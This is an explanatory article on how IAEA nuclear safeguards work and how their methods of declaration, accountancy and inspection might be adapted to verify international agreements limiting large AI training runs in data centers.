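# Nuclear safeguards as a model for declaring and inspecting AI data centers

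## How nuclear safeguards work and why they are proposed for AI computing

Nuclear safeguards are the measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization, uses to verify that states keep a pledge not to use nuclear material or facilities for weapons. A state declares what it holds, and IAEA inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. Since 2023, company heads, officials and researchers have suggested a similar arrangement for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, in which states would declare the large data centers where companies train such systems and international inspectors would visit them. No such inspectorate exists, but the proposals have become detailed, and many are based partly on the IAEA's working methods.

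### The pledge and the people who check it

The pledge comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. Each party without nuclear weapons commits not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities (IAEA, 2022). The five parties that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) made no such commitment, but they let the IAEA into selected facilities under voluntary agreements.

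A state without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in the peaceful activities the state controls, wherever they take place. The agreement follows a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153 after its document number.

Each state must run a national system that records and measures its nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies the system's findings. The model text requires inspectors to make full use of the state's accounts and avoid repeating its work, which keeps the inspectorate small. Around 2022, the IAEA's safeguards department had some 870 people, about 275 of them inspectors who regularly went into the field, for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Because the IAEA starts from figures supplied by the government it is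 checking, the model text also provides for independent measurements by the inspectors.

Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 gives the aim of safeguards as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion includes removing material "for purposes unknown" as well as using it for a bomb, so the IAEA need not prove that anybody is building a weapon. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out, and inspectors plan their work around that amount rather than trying to account for every gram. Detection is timely if it comes early enough for other governments to respond before the state has a weapon. The paragraph does not mention physically preventing diversion, and inspectors have no power to do so. To the extent that safeguards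 prevent diversion, they do so because governments expect to be caught.

### One consignment of fuel

Suppose a power company in a state without nuclear weapons buys 40 fuel assemblies, the bundles of uranium-filled rods that go into a reactor core, from a domestic fabrication plant. The uranium has already been under safeguards for some time. The system does not cover mining and ore processing. The full procedures begin once the material has a composition and purity suitable for making fuel or for enrichment and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it.

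The state divides its nuclear industry into material balance areas and records the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays in each one. The fabrication plant is one area and the reactor is another. When the plant sends the assemblies to the reactor, the plant records a shipment and the reactor records a receipt. If the two figures disagree, the state has to investigate. The operators pass their records to a national authority, which reports the change to the IAEA. At this point the IAEA has only the state's unverified claim that the reactor holds 40 more assemblies than before.

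Operators then make a physical count, usually about once a year. At a reactor, they mostly count whole assemblies and read their serial numbers. At a plant that handles uranium powder, staff have to weigh containers and analyze samples, which introduces measurement error into the accounts. Suppose the reactor site began the period with 200 assemblies in its core and storage pond, received the 40 new ones and shipped none. The books then show 240. If operators count 239, the missing assembly is material unaccounted for, the difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory. Keeping books and comparing them with a physical count is called material accountancy, and INFCIRC/153 makes it the fundamental safeguards measure.

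Counting the fuel establishes only how much is there on the day of the count. After the crew has loaded new fuel and closed the reactor, inspectors can seal the closure and point cameras at the storage pond. Such seals, cameras and sensors are called containment and surveillance. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recordings show nobody removing fuel from the pond, the inspectors have continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the fuel has been, and do not need to verify it again.

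On that visit the inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports to the IAEA. They check the seals and recordings, count some or all of the accessible assemblies, and may take a radiation reading to confirm that an item contains uranium and is not a dummy. The model text allows random sampling and directs the IAEA to concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle nearest to weapon-usable material. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, used nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. That averages roughly two visits a year for each of the more than 1,400 facilities and other locations it covers, though the IAEA spreads its visits very unevenly and relies on the seals and cameras between them.

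For each material balance area, the IAEA states how much material is unaccounted for over the period, with the limits of accuracy. It then combines the results for all of a state's areas with whatever else it knows about the state, and publishes a conclusion once a year. That conclusion is one sentence, to the effect that the state's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, and the 40 assemblies are a very small part of the material it covers.

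### Correct declarations and complete ones

That account covers only fuel that the state had declared. A government could pass every count while feeding unreported uranium to a secret enrichment plant, as Iraq's hidden program showed after the 1991 Gulf War. In March 1995, the IAEA's Board of Governors responded that the system should verify both the "correctness and completeness" of a state's declaration, as quoted in an IAEA report on state-level safeguards (IAEA, 2013). This means checking that the declaration accurately describes what it lists and that it leaves nothing out.

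The Board read this aim into the comprehensive agreements that states had already signed, but inspectors lacked the means to pursue it. In 1997 the Board supplied much of what they needed with the Additional Protocol (model text INFCIRC/540), a supplement that widens what a state declares and where inspectors may go. Each state decides separately whether to accept it. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's Board in June, describes a comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol together as the current standard of verification under the NPT.

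Not every state meets that standard. According to Elbalad News' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language account of the IAEA's annual safeguards statement, the agency applied safeguards in 190 states during 2025. Of these, 182 had a comprehensive agreement in force, and 138 of the 182 also had an Additional Protocol. The 182 divide as follows.

| States with a comprehensive agreement, 2025 | Number | The IAEA's conclusion |
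|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation still open | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| No Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Outdated protocol for states with little or no nuclear activity | 11 | None |
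| Iran | 1 | None for material it had earlier declared at several facilities |

The European Union noted that Guinea and Somalia brought both instruments into force in 2026. If nothing else has changed, this raises the totals to 184 and 140.

The IAEA has drawn what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, for 75 of 182 states, or about 41%. In the 63 states whose evaluations are still open, it has the wider rights granted by the Protocol but has not yet established that nothing is missing from their declarations. Nearly three decades after the Protocol, checking a list remains much easier than showing that it is complete. An inspectorate for AI data centers would face the same two tasks and would probably also find the second harder.

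### Why the proposals count chips

An AI chip is a processor specialized for AI and used in data centers. The term excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. An AI data center is a building or campus that holds thousands of AI chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands, along with the network that connects them and their power and cooling equipment.

Companies need so many chips because training a model means feeding it a vast body of text, images or other examples in batches, and adjusting the model's internal numbers after each batch so that its output comes a little closer to the desired one. Analysts usually measure this work by counting FLOPs, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, over the whole training run. They usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia.

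Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a round figure for illustration and not a proposed limit. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if it achieves 40% of that in practice, the calculation goes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 8,000 years on one chip.

A company needs about 29,000 H100s working together to finish the run in 100 days. The chips have to combine their adjustments repeatedly throughout, so it is by far easiest to put them close together on very fast connections. The result is a large industrial site with a power supply in the tens of megawatts.

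Computing power is easier to inspect than the other two main ingredients of an AI system, algorithms and data, because it comes from physical chips. A chip sits in one place, draws electricity and can carry a serial number, and making another requires a kind of factory that very few firms in the world can run. Algorithms, which can fit in a few pages, and data can both be copied without taking anything from the owner, so a count of copies would quickly be out of date.

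There is some evidence that outsiders can count large sites without a right to enter them. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish news report, describes how the International Energy Agency (a separate body from the IAEA) estimated the industry's growth from yearly shipments of AI servers and satellite images of 93 large AI sites under construction. The agency estimated that 17 gigawatts of capacity had already been built, ten times the figure 24 months earlier, and expected about 50 gigawatts once the sites are finished. The industry has a reputation for secrecy, but nobody was trying to hide these projects from a treaty, so the estimates are better evidence that outsiders could check a state's declaration than that they could find what it left out.

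According to the same report, China, the United States and the European Union have 80% of the world's data center capacity of all kinds. An agreement on AI would therefore need relatively few parties to cover most of that capacity. But China and the United States are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT and have never had to accept comprehensive safeguards, so an AI inspectorate would have to begin with two governments that the nuclear system largely exempts.

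Chips also differ from uranium in that they can be misused without being moved. Uranium has to leave the reactor or store to go into a bomb, so the inventory comes up short. The same chip can be used to answer customers' questions one day and for a forbidden training run the next, and even a perfect inventory of chips would not detect the violation.

### A pledge for AI

Nuclear safeguards verify that states keep a promise, so AI safeguards would also need a promise to verify. Published proposals differ in what they would forbid. In a simple version, which can serve as a running example, each state promises that nobody on its territory or under its control will carry out a training run above a set size without authorization. It also promises to declare every large cluster of AI chips. A cluster is a group of chips on one network that can work on a single task. States would have to negotiate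 a numerical threshold for "large".

A state could break this pledge by running an unauthorized training job in a data center it has declared. It could also build a data center with enough chips to fall under the agreement, never report it, and train there. The nuclear equivalents are diversion from a declared plant and a secret program. The duty to declare clusters is meant to let inspectors check the ban on unauthorized runs. Without declarations, inspectors would not know where to look, and finding a large data center they had not known about would not be evidence that its owner had broken the agreement.

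The published text closest to the example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that forbids large training runs outright. Its article on chip use gives inspectors several ways to tell forbidden training from permitted inference, the everyday running of a finished model. One is to limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training on many chips depends on fast links far more than inference does. If the treaty's technical body decides that no available method gives enough assurance, the state must switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep confirming that they are off. This rule is blunt and expensive for the owner, but inspectors who may be unable to tell what a machine is computing can instead check that it is off, which is close to what the IAEA does every day with seals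 and cameras.

### From the calls of 2023 to draft treaties

The idea became widely known in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post, *Governance of superintelligence*, that the world would probably eventually need something like an IAEA for the most powerful AI efforts, with authority to inspect systems above a threshold of capability or computing power. In June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favor an AI agency modeled on the IAEA. Neither statement described in detail what inspectors would do. Yonadav Shavit had begun to address that question in March 2023 in a technical paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposed a way to check, from records on the chips themselves, whether their owner had used them for a large training run.

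Later work is mostly about such practical matters. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how countries could check each other's compliance with three example policy goals. They found that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argued that states can often make up for this by letting people in to see what a data center is doing. This makes much of the difficulty political rather than technical, and they acknowledge that their approach depends on "significant political will".

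*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes as its model the IAEA's full combination of inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples, satellite images and material accountancy, arguing that it makes violations detectable in practice. Its examples are Iran's undeclared enrichment work in the early 2000s and the discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. Both were real successes, but less clear-cut than the paper suggests. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, before IAEA inspectors went there, and North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb after it was caught. In June 2026 the European Union complained that the IAEA could no longer verify the highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared. The nuclear record supports the claim that layered inspection detects many violations, but it does not show that detection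 is enough to stop them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows more selectively, applying individual IAEA practices to data centers. One is design information verification, in which inspectors check that an operator has built and runs a facility as declared. In a data center, they would use it to check for hidden rooms containing more chips. Cameras would show whether anyone had removed chips or tampered with them or the monitoring equipment. Data centers commonly have security cameras already, according to the paper. Its approach to undeclared sites combines satellite images, news reports and suppliers' documents with inspections of suspected locations.

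Sources disagree about how soon inspections of AI data centers could begin. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats even trial inspections as a long-term goal and leaves them to the fifth phase of its plan. It notes that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before states agreed on the model text for inspections. It also notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection obstructed arms control during the Cold War, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the available tools, rates physical inspection of data centers as deployable now, but warns that it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The survey also cites a finding by Brundage and colleagues that the highest level of assurance, which requires short-notice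 visits, tests on hardware samples and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. Inspections could therefore start now if data center owners and their governments agreed, but they might not catch a determined cheat. Waiting thirteen years would also be risky, because the industry's largest sites have grown tenfold in two years.

As of late 2026, no international body is responsible for collecting declarations of AI data centers or inspecting them, and officials and experts describe modest prospects for such a system. In October 2026, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy said in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is difficult to control. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in July, in RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля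 над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, since the "algorithmic universe" was too complex for anyone to follow what was happening in Russia, China and the United States at once. The headline's claim that he opposes global control of AI is stronger than what he said. His doubt concerned algorithms, which the data center proposals deliberately leave uncounted. He also recommended a practical approach with some common criteria, in which officials would work with the leading AI companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company.

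## Deciding what to count and how much of it matters

An inspectorate can't watch everything a state owns, so it has to choose what to count, how large a loss matters and how soon it needs to notice one. The IAEA still relies on figures for nuclear material that its advisers proposed in the 1970s. An AI inspectorate could copy the method, but its figures would depend on software that improves every year.

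### Quantities and times for nuclear material

In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA sets the significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg. For enriched uranium, it counts only the uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel. These figures allow for material that a state would lose in processing.

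Each kind of material also has a conversion time, the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn it into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state already has the necessary plants, has rehearsed with a substitute metal, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate excludes transport and final assembly. The IAEA uses conversion times to set detection goals, the longest that a diversion should go unnoticed. The goals below come from the 2001 edition of the agency's glossary and apply to states where it has not ruled out hidden nuclear activity. It may allow longer for other states.

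| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The quantity determines how much inspectors check, and the time determines how often. Suppose each of the 40 new fuel assemblies in the earlier example holds 450 kg of uranium, 4% of it uranium-235. Each assembly then contains 18 kg of uranium-235, so a thief would need five to exceed 75 kg. If he replaced five with dummies and inspectors tested 14 of the 40 at random, they would have a 90% chance of picking at least one dummy. If they tested only two, the chance would be 24%. The IAEA's 2001 glossary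 gives 90% as its "high" detection probability and 20% as its "low" one, so meeting the high one here means testing seven times as many assemblies. Because the fuel is low-enriched, one such check a year meets the time goal.

The requirements tighten once the reactor has burned the fuel. Spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, according to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Two spent assemblies would therefore hold about 9 kg, more than a significant quantity, so inspectors have to notice when fewer assemblies are missing. The detection goal also falls from a year to three months, so they have to check four times as often.

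These yardsticks are less scientific than they look. An IAEA advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines. Cochran, writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organization, argued that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too large. He also found it puzzling that the IAEA allows a month to detect the loss of material that a state could turn into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. The shorter figure is realistic, since by his reconstruction Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He added that tight budgets and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than even the official goals required.

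If Cochran is right, the IAEA has worked for decades with quantities that are too lenient. Those quantities have still been useful, because everyone can plan around them and the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not change from year to year.

### Chips as a rate of work

The number of chips that matters depends on how long they run, because a chip contributes to a training run only while it is working on it, whereas a stolen kilogram of plutonium is still a kilogram a year later. The closest nuclear equivalent to a set of chips is a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium, which engineers rate by the enrichment work it can do in a year. A plant with twice the capacity can make the same amount of material in half the time. Cochran quotes an estimate that a plant with a capacity of 5,000 separative work units a year could produce 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium in that time, close to one significant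 quantity.

The calculation for chips starts from the size of the training run an agreement is meant to catch. The earlier estimate of 29,000 H100s for 10²⁶ FLOP used a rounded chip speed and allowed 100 days. This one assumes the state wants to finish in 90 days. The H100's rated speed at 16-bit precision is 989 teraFLOP (989 × 10¹² operations) per second, and the chips are again assumed to achieve 40% of it.

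- Work done by one chip each second: 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁴ FLOP
- Seconds in 90 days: 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.78 × 10⁶
- Work done by one chip in 90 days: about 3.08 × 10²¹ FLOP
- Chips needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (3.08 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,500

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 3,250 chips over the same period, and one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP about 162,500.

The number of chips needed for the 10²⁶ run depends on their numerical precision and utilization. Many chips work faster at lower precision. An H100 doubles its rated speed at 8-bit precision, and an operator who used that format at 50% utilization could finish the run with about 13,000 chips instead of 32,500. An agreement would have to specify how to count such operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit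 equivalent, whichever total is higher. This prevents a developer from lowering a run's counted total by changing the number format, but it does not slow the chips down.

The closest thing to a fixed quantity is chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. On the first set of assumptions, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. A company could reach that total with 32,500 chips in 90 days or 8,000 chips in a year. Inspectors who doubt a measurement of plutonium can weigh it again, but once computing is finished they can only examine the records of it.

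Timeliness also works differently for data centers. The IAEA's detection goal depends on the form of the material, so a large store of spent fuel has the same three-month goal as a small one. In a data center, the time needed to complete a forbidden run depends on the size of the site. An operator who diverted every chip to such a run would need 90 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with 32,500 H100s, 29 days with 100,000, and about three days with a million. Like the IAEA's conversion times, these figures assume the operator has everything else ready, in this case the data and the software. Periodic visits might therefore be enough at the smaller sites, while the largest would need some form of continuous monitoring. Even then, an alarm might come too late for other governments to respond.

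### A quantity that shrinks

AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing by improving model design, training procedures and data. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a training run that takes 32,500 chips today will take about 3,600 in two years. If it falls sixfold each year, the run will take about 900.

| Size of run today | H100s needed for 90 days | For the same capability in two years, at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
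|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 360 | 90 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 3,600 | 900 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 162,500 | 18,000 | 4,500 |

The amount of material needed for a bomb also depends on the designer's skill, but much less. In the estimates that Cochran reproduces, a 20-kiloton weapon takes 6 kg of plutonium with low technical capability and 3 kg with high capability. For highly enriched uranium, the figures are 16 kg and 5 kg. The most skilled designers therefore need about a half to a third as much material as the least skilled, and they can't repeat that saving every year because of physical limits.

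How fast the chip quantity shrinks is uncertain. The draft treaty's threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. After two years, the 32,500-chip quantity would fall to 1,200 at the fast end of this range and 9,900 at the slow end. The sixfold case is slightly outside the range but still worth planning for, because the estimate is based on language models up to 2023 and later training methods may have improved at a different pace.

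Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction in the computing power needed, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A comparable invention would cut the 32,500 chips to about 4,500 as soon as developers adopted it. An inspectorate that reviewed its threshold once a year could use a badly outdated figure for most of that year.

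### Whether revising the threshold is enough

Rule-makers could address this by revising the threshold regularly, but they disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Erben and colleagues recommended raising that threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. The largest training runs have been doubling in size about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to regulate only the most advanced models. But a treaty meant to keep everyone below a certain level of capability has to lower its threshold over time, because developers can reach the same capability with less and less computing.

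Lowering the threshold keeps the definition of a violation up to date, but it also brings in smaller sites, which are far more numerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s. The estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000 for those above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Many of these buildings contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to establish which ones do. Their task would be roughly the size of the IAEA's, which covers about 1,400 facilities and other locations, if the threshold were 10 megawatts, and could be twenty times larger if it were 0.1 megawatts.

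Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect two controls to hold up fairly well as the threshold falls. Inspectors can monitor a declared site of any size, though the total cost rises, and they can track new chips from the few factories that make them. The search for hidden sites fails first. The paper estimates that outsiders can still detect most unconcealed sites down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 32,500-chip run would fall below that size after about 13 months if gains were threefold a year, or eight months if they were sixfold.

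Revising a threshold also requires governments to agree. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A government whose companies had just built hundreds of sites below the old threshold would have a strong reason to veto a lower one.

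Periodic revision of the threshold is therefore necessary, but it can keep a system based on large data centers working only for a limited time, probably a few years at the estimated rates. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their draft agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training. A weaker agreement could leave research unrestricted, but its members would have to expect the threshold to become unenforceable eventually.

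### The thresholds in existing proposals

The published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand in what they would forbid. The table draws on a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, which also covers *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Both set limits on processing speed, which the table converts into numbers of H100s. The last column shows how long hardware exactly at the speed or cluster limit would take to reach the training-run limit, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization.

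| Proposal | Limits on a training run (FLOP) | Limits on speed or cluster size | Time to reach the run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement* | 10²² monitored, 10²⁴ banned | 16 H100-equivalents | 18 days to the first, 5 years to the second |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ banned | None | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ licensed, 10²⁷ banned | About 100 H100s licensed, 10,000 banned | 8 years in each case |
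| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ licensed, 10²⁷ banned | About 1,000 H100s licensed, 100,000 banned | 9½ months in each case |

The last column shows the effect of a hardware limit. Inspectors cannot see a training run directly, so the limit has to be low enough that a run on unsupervised chips would take impractically long. Eight years is ample, because better chips and algorithms would overtake the project before it finished. Nine and a half months may be too short, since a company might be willing to wait about that long.

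The draft treaty sets the lowest hardware limit. It would count any set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents as a covered cluster, which the state would have to declare and open to monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose this number partly because few private individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They also wanted the limit low enough to make a forbidden run impractical. Under their assumptions of 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They concede that clusters this small would be hard to find and that the limit might still have to fall, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents.

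Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times that much. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous system, and that a low limit leaves room for better algorithms. The two most permissive proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what 10²⁷ does now in a little over six years. A government that chose the higher limit would be assuming that systems trained with that much compute are safe, and it would have to start lowering the limit almost immediately to keep more capable systems from being trained under it.

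The United States has already tried a much higher hardware threshold. It required cloud companies to report clusters with fast networking that were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The order was in force from October 2023 until January 2025, when a new administration revoked it. It relied on the companies' own figures, which nobody checked independently.

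### Which hardware to leave out

The IAEA weights uranium by enrichment, using a unit called the effective kilogram. For most enriched uranium, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of uranium enriched to 4% counts as 1.6 effective kilograms, and a tonne of natural uranium as 0.1. The H100-equivalent is a similar unit that weights chips by speed, so 48 chips that each have a third of the H100's speed count as 16 H100-equivalents.

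Because the unit already discounts slow chips, an agreement does not need a separate exemption for old ones. Scher and colleagues oppose such an exemption even though new production will soon make the existing stock a small share of the total, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Better algorithms strengthen the argument. If 3,600 H100-equivalents can do two years from now what 32,500 do today, a warehouse of retired chips becomes more useful to a cheat over time, even as the chips become obsolete.

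The draft treaty also covers clusters whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This would catch an operator who linked together slower chips with plenty of memory.

Consumer graphics cards are harder to deal with. They can train models, but many millions of people own them, mostly to play games. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude both these cards and ordinary processors from their analysis and leave them to later research. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is feasible and consider it morally undesirable in any case. For now, the exclusion matters little. If a card had a tenth of an H100's speed, the 10²⁶ run would take 325,000 of them, with much slower connections between them than a data center provides. After two years of sixfold annual gains, it would take 9,000, which would fit in a warehouse.

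A sensible compromise is to exempt consumer cards in ordinary quantities but count any large collection in one place. The draft treaty could accommodate this, because its definition of AI chips may include hardware not designed for AI that can still be used for it effectively. Ordinary processors are much slower at the arithmetic involved and sit in almost every office and server room. Counting them would add an enormous number of sites but very little computing power, so there is a good case for leaving them out altogether until the threshold is much lower.

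### Training that does not happen in one large run

The calculations so far assume one long training run in one place. Developers increasingly add to a model's abilities after that run, through post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. A threshold that covered only the original run would miss this work, so the draft treaty bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models.

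That limit does not fit well with the 16-chip rule. If 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, they reach 10²³ in 73. A small group could take a powerful published model and train it past the legal limit in about ten weeks without owning enough chips to have to declare them. To make the post-training ban as hard to evade as the main one, the chip threshold would have to fall to one or two, which no inspectorate could enforce. An agreement would also need to count all of a model's post-training together. Otherwise a developer could stay legal by splitting the work into several runs, each just under the limit.

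Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to separate from inference. Much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at problems, which is the same kind of work as answering customers. Whoever writes the threshold has to decide whether those operations count. Excluding them could make the official size of a run a small fraction of the computing that went into it, but counting them requires companies to track which answers they later use for training.

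A limit on training does not prevent gains from inference, because some models can solve harder problems when they compute for longer before answering. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates on preventing training and that controls on inference would have to be more intrusive. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research very far on their own. The case for counting only training depends on that judgment, which needs rechecking with each new generation of models.

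A developer could also split one run among several sites. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization takes about 325 H100s, which could be divided into 21 groups of no more than 16. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP under the same conditions takes more than 2,000 such groups, which would be very difficult to organize in secret. A low threshold is therefore easier to evade by splitting the work than a high one, unless the limit on cluster size is lowered too.

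The IAEA faces a similar problem in what it calls protracted diversion, where a state removes material in many small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. Its inspectors look for this by comparing totals over an accounting period. The equivalent for chips is to count linked sites together. Under the draft treaty, chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on the same task. The last condition is the most important, because developers are learning to train over slow connections and may soon not need 25 gigabits per second. It is also the hardest to apply, because although inspectors can measure the capacity of a cable between two buildings, they can't establish that 21 small sites are working on one task unless they already know the sites exist.

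## Deciding who must declare what

Thresholds determine which clusters an agreement covers, but inspectors also need to know where those clusters are. At the start, only governments and the companies under their jurisdiction can provide a full list. The IAEA has long asked for such lists. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, trace the practice to 1959, when the agency specified the reports it wanted on a single Japanese research reactor fueled with Canadian uranium. Its forms are now detailed enough to serve as a rough draft of the forms for data centers.

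### What a state reports to the IAEA

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state must first report all its nuclear material subject to safeguards, within 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA uses this report to set up an opening inventory, then adds to it or subtracts from it with every later report.

The state also sends design information on each facility, including its purpose, capacity, location and general layout, the route that material takes through it, and the operator's accounting procedures. Originally a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant might be nearly finished. In 1992 the IAEA's Board asked for preliminary designs as soon as a government decides to build a facility or authorizes someone else to build it, a rule known as modified Code 3.1. Iran announced in 2007 that it was going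 back to the old rule, but the IAEA held that a state cannot drop the newer one on its own. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant it was already building inside a mountain at Fordow.

Once a plant is running, the state keeps its books current with three kinds of report. *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use*, a specimen text for an imaginary country called Neptune, lists them as the inventory change report, the physical inventory listing and the material balance report. When the fabrication plant in the earlier example ships its 40 assemblies, the state sends an inventory change report with the date, the type of change and the receiver. After the yearly count, it sends a physical inventory listing, which covers every item on hand, and a material balance report, which compares the count with the books. The data fields in the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangements,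 General Part* (2017) include a code for the measurement point in the plant, and a state can attach a note to explain an odd entry.

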